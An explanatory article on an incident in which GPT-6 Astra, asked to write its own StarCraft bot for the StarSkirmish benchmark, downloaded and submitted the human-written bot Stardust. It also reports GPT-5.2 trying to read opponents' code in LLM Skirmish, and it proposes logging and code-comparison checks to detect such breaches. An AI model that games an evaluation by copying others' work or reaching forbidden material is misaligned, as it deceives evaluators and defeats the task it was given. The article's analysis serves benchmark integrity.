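StarSkirmish tests language models' programming by having them write C++ programs that play the Protoss race in StarCraft: Brood War. On October 2, 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra brought another programmer's bot into the test. Kai McPheeters, who created StarSkirmish, wrote in a post reproduced by La Nación that Astra "just cheated by downloading a copy of Stardust", which he called the top-rated human-written bot.

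Astra was working as a programmer and never commanded a unit in the game. It was not a reinforcement learning player like AlphaStar or a QMIX team, so we can learn little from the episode about how such players behave. AlphaStar could only give orders inside the game, and none of them could fetch a rival's code.

Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote Stardust in 2020. According to Clubic, no language model has scored higher than Stardust's 100 points on StarSkirmish. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly tied for first among the language models.

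Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft* places the episode in Hillclimb, a longer version of the benchmark without the original's one-hour limit for writing a bot. In Hillclimb, Astra and Claude had to improve their bots step by step and work up through five levels of opponents, with Stardust and another human-written bot, PurpleWave, at the top. Many news reports state that Astra had only one hour, but McPheeters's own posts fit Hillclimb better, since he mentions "Tier A opponents" and let Astra continue after he stepped in.

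If so, Astra copied one of the last opponents it was supposed to beat.

### What the rules allowed

McPheeters called the download cheating, but he didn't cite a rule in the posts that the press quoted. Bauer gives the most specific account in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*. He reports that the models could practice against established bots but were expressly forbidden to read the bots' source code.

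If Astra's instructions included that ban, it broke a stated rule. If they only told it to build a bot that wins, it found an unintended solution, like the agent that flew its buildings away. Kicevski (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*, compares the episode with an earlier AI model that used glitches to finish Sonic the Hedgehog faster. Astra's case differs because it handed in someone else's work when its task was to write its own bot, while the earlier model still played the game it was given. Bauer's account is second-hand, but it suggests that Astra more likely broke a rule.

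Bot contests do not always forbid copying, and the yearly contest for human programmers even encouraged newcomers to build on published bots. Stardust's code is public too, but bmnielsen explains in *Stardust* that its license bars anyone from entering a modified version in a StarCraft AI competition without his written consent. He added this condition after many barely changed copies of his previous bot, Locutus, entered tournaments in 2018, and he is strictest about versions that play Protoss. It is debatable whether the condition covers an unmodified copy in a benchmark for language models.

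### What access Astra had

Playtech reports that models in the original benchmark can compile their code, play practice matches and study records of those matches. Astra must also have had some internet access, because it downloaded Stardust. Clubic draws the same conclusion, but in his quoted posts McPheeters doesn't say whether he allowed this access on purpose, for example so that models could look up documentation.

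Accounts also differ on who noticed the copy. Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026) credits McPheeters, while 24 Канал's *GPT-6 Astra від OpenAI змусили грати у відеогру* credits people watching the matches. One of those viewers, the esports journalist Rod Breslau, described the copying on X. None of these accounts explains what revealed the copying, or how many games Astra had played with the copied bot by then.

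McPheeters and Breslau both described Astra as frustrated after seeing a series of losses followed by a download. Playtech points out that there is no evidence of anger or of a moral decision to cheat. The same sequence would occur if the model had tried several ways to improve its results and then downloaded a stronger program.

### What the rollback could undo

McPheeters said he was rolling back Astra's code so that it was "not contaminated" and letting the model continue. According to Clubic, he reported within hours that its bot was beating top-level programs.

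The rollback removed Stardust from Astra's code, but not necessarily from the session record that a language model works from. If that record still contained parts of Stardust, Astra could have reused its ideas without copying any code. The press accounts mention only a rollback of the code, so the later wins are weaker evidence of independent work than wins from a fresh session would be.

On October 4, McPheeters advertised a match between Astra and the bot Pluto. In another post that day, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), he asked whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000. Two hours later he answered that it could not. Slashdot doesn't name the opponent, but it was probably Pluto.

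Some reports treat the copying as part of a wider pattern. Adnkronos' *GPT-6 Astra perde a StarCraft e, per vincere, decide di barare* argues that recent models tend to look for forbidden shortcuts when they could report that they are stuck. One incident in one run can't show how often this happens. To find out, McPheeters would have to repeat the test many times, with and without internet access, and count the attempts to break the rules.

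### Reading opponents' plans in LLM Skirmish

A similar problem came up earlier in 2026 in LLM Skirmish, a benchmark where language models also write programs that fight each other. It draws on Screeps, a strategy game that people play by writing JavaScript, rather than StarCraft. The benchmark's author reported that GPT-5.2 tried to read its opponents' strategies in advance.

Knowing an opponent's code would be a large advantage, because a program could prepare the exact counter without scouting. The standings don't show whether an attempt to read that code succeeded. GPT-5.2 finished second, behind Claude Opus 4.5, which won 85 of its 100 games. A model could finish second honestly or by reading its opponents' code, and a failed attempt to read it would not be detectable from the win rate.

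### How to detect a breach

Using Stardust would have raised Astra's win rate, but so would a good new idea. At most, the results could have hinted that Astra was using Stardust. Two copies of the same program should each win about half their games against each other, so an even record against Stardust combined with easy wins over weaker bots would be suspicious, but an original bot of equal strength could produce the same results.

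To find out where a program came from, an organizer has to look at how the model made it. Several checks would help, and each has gaps:

| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log of internet requests | The download of a rival bot | Files already on the machine |
| Log of commands and opened files | Attempts to read a rival's code, including failed ones | Code the model remembers from its training |
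| Saved version after every change | A large block of finished code that appears at once | Copying in small pieces |
| Comparison with known bots' code | Long matching passages | A thorough rewrite |
| Comparison of recorded games | The same openings and the same reactions | A copy with a changed strategy |

A human also needs to judge matching code. Stardust uses an existing library to analyze the terrain and a modified version of another program to simulate fights. An honest developer could use both in another bot, which would then share many lines with Stardust.

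Contests between human programmers already have some of these checks. Under rules published by Memorial University, entrants supply build instructions where necessary, and each bot gets one folder to read from and another to write to. If the organizers build every entry themselves, they know which source code produced the program that plays. The folders limit what a bot can read during a match. Neither rule lets organizers check what a bot's author read while writing it, so a test of language models also needs the logs.

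Reading the logs after a match can detect a breach but not prevent it. Cutting off internet access would have prevented the download, just as AlphaStar's cap prevented extra actions. A model might still write parts of Stardust from memory, because the code has been public for years and could be in its training data.
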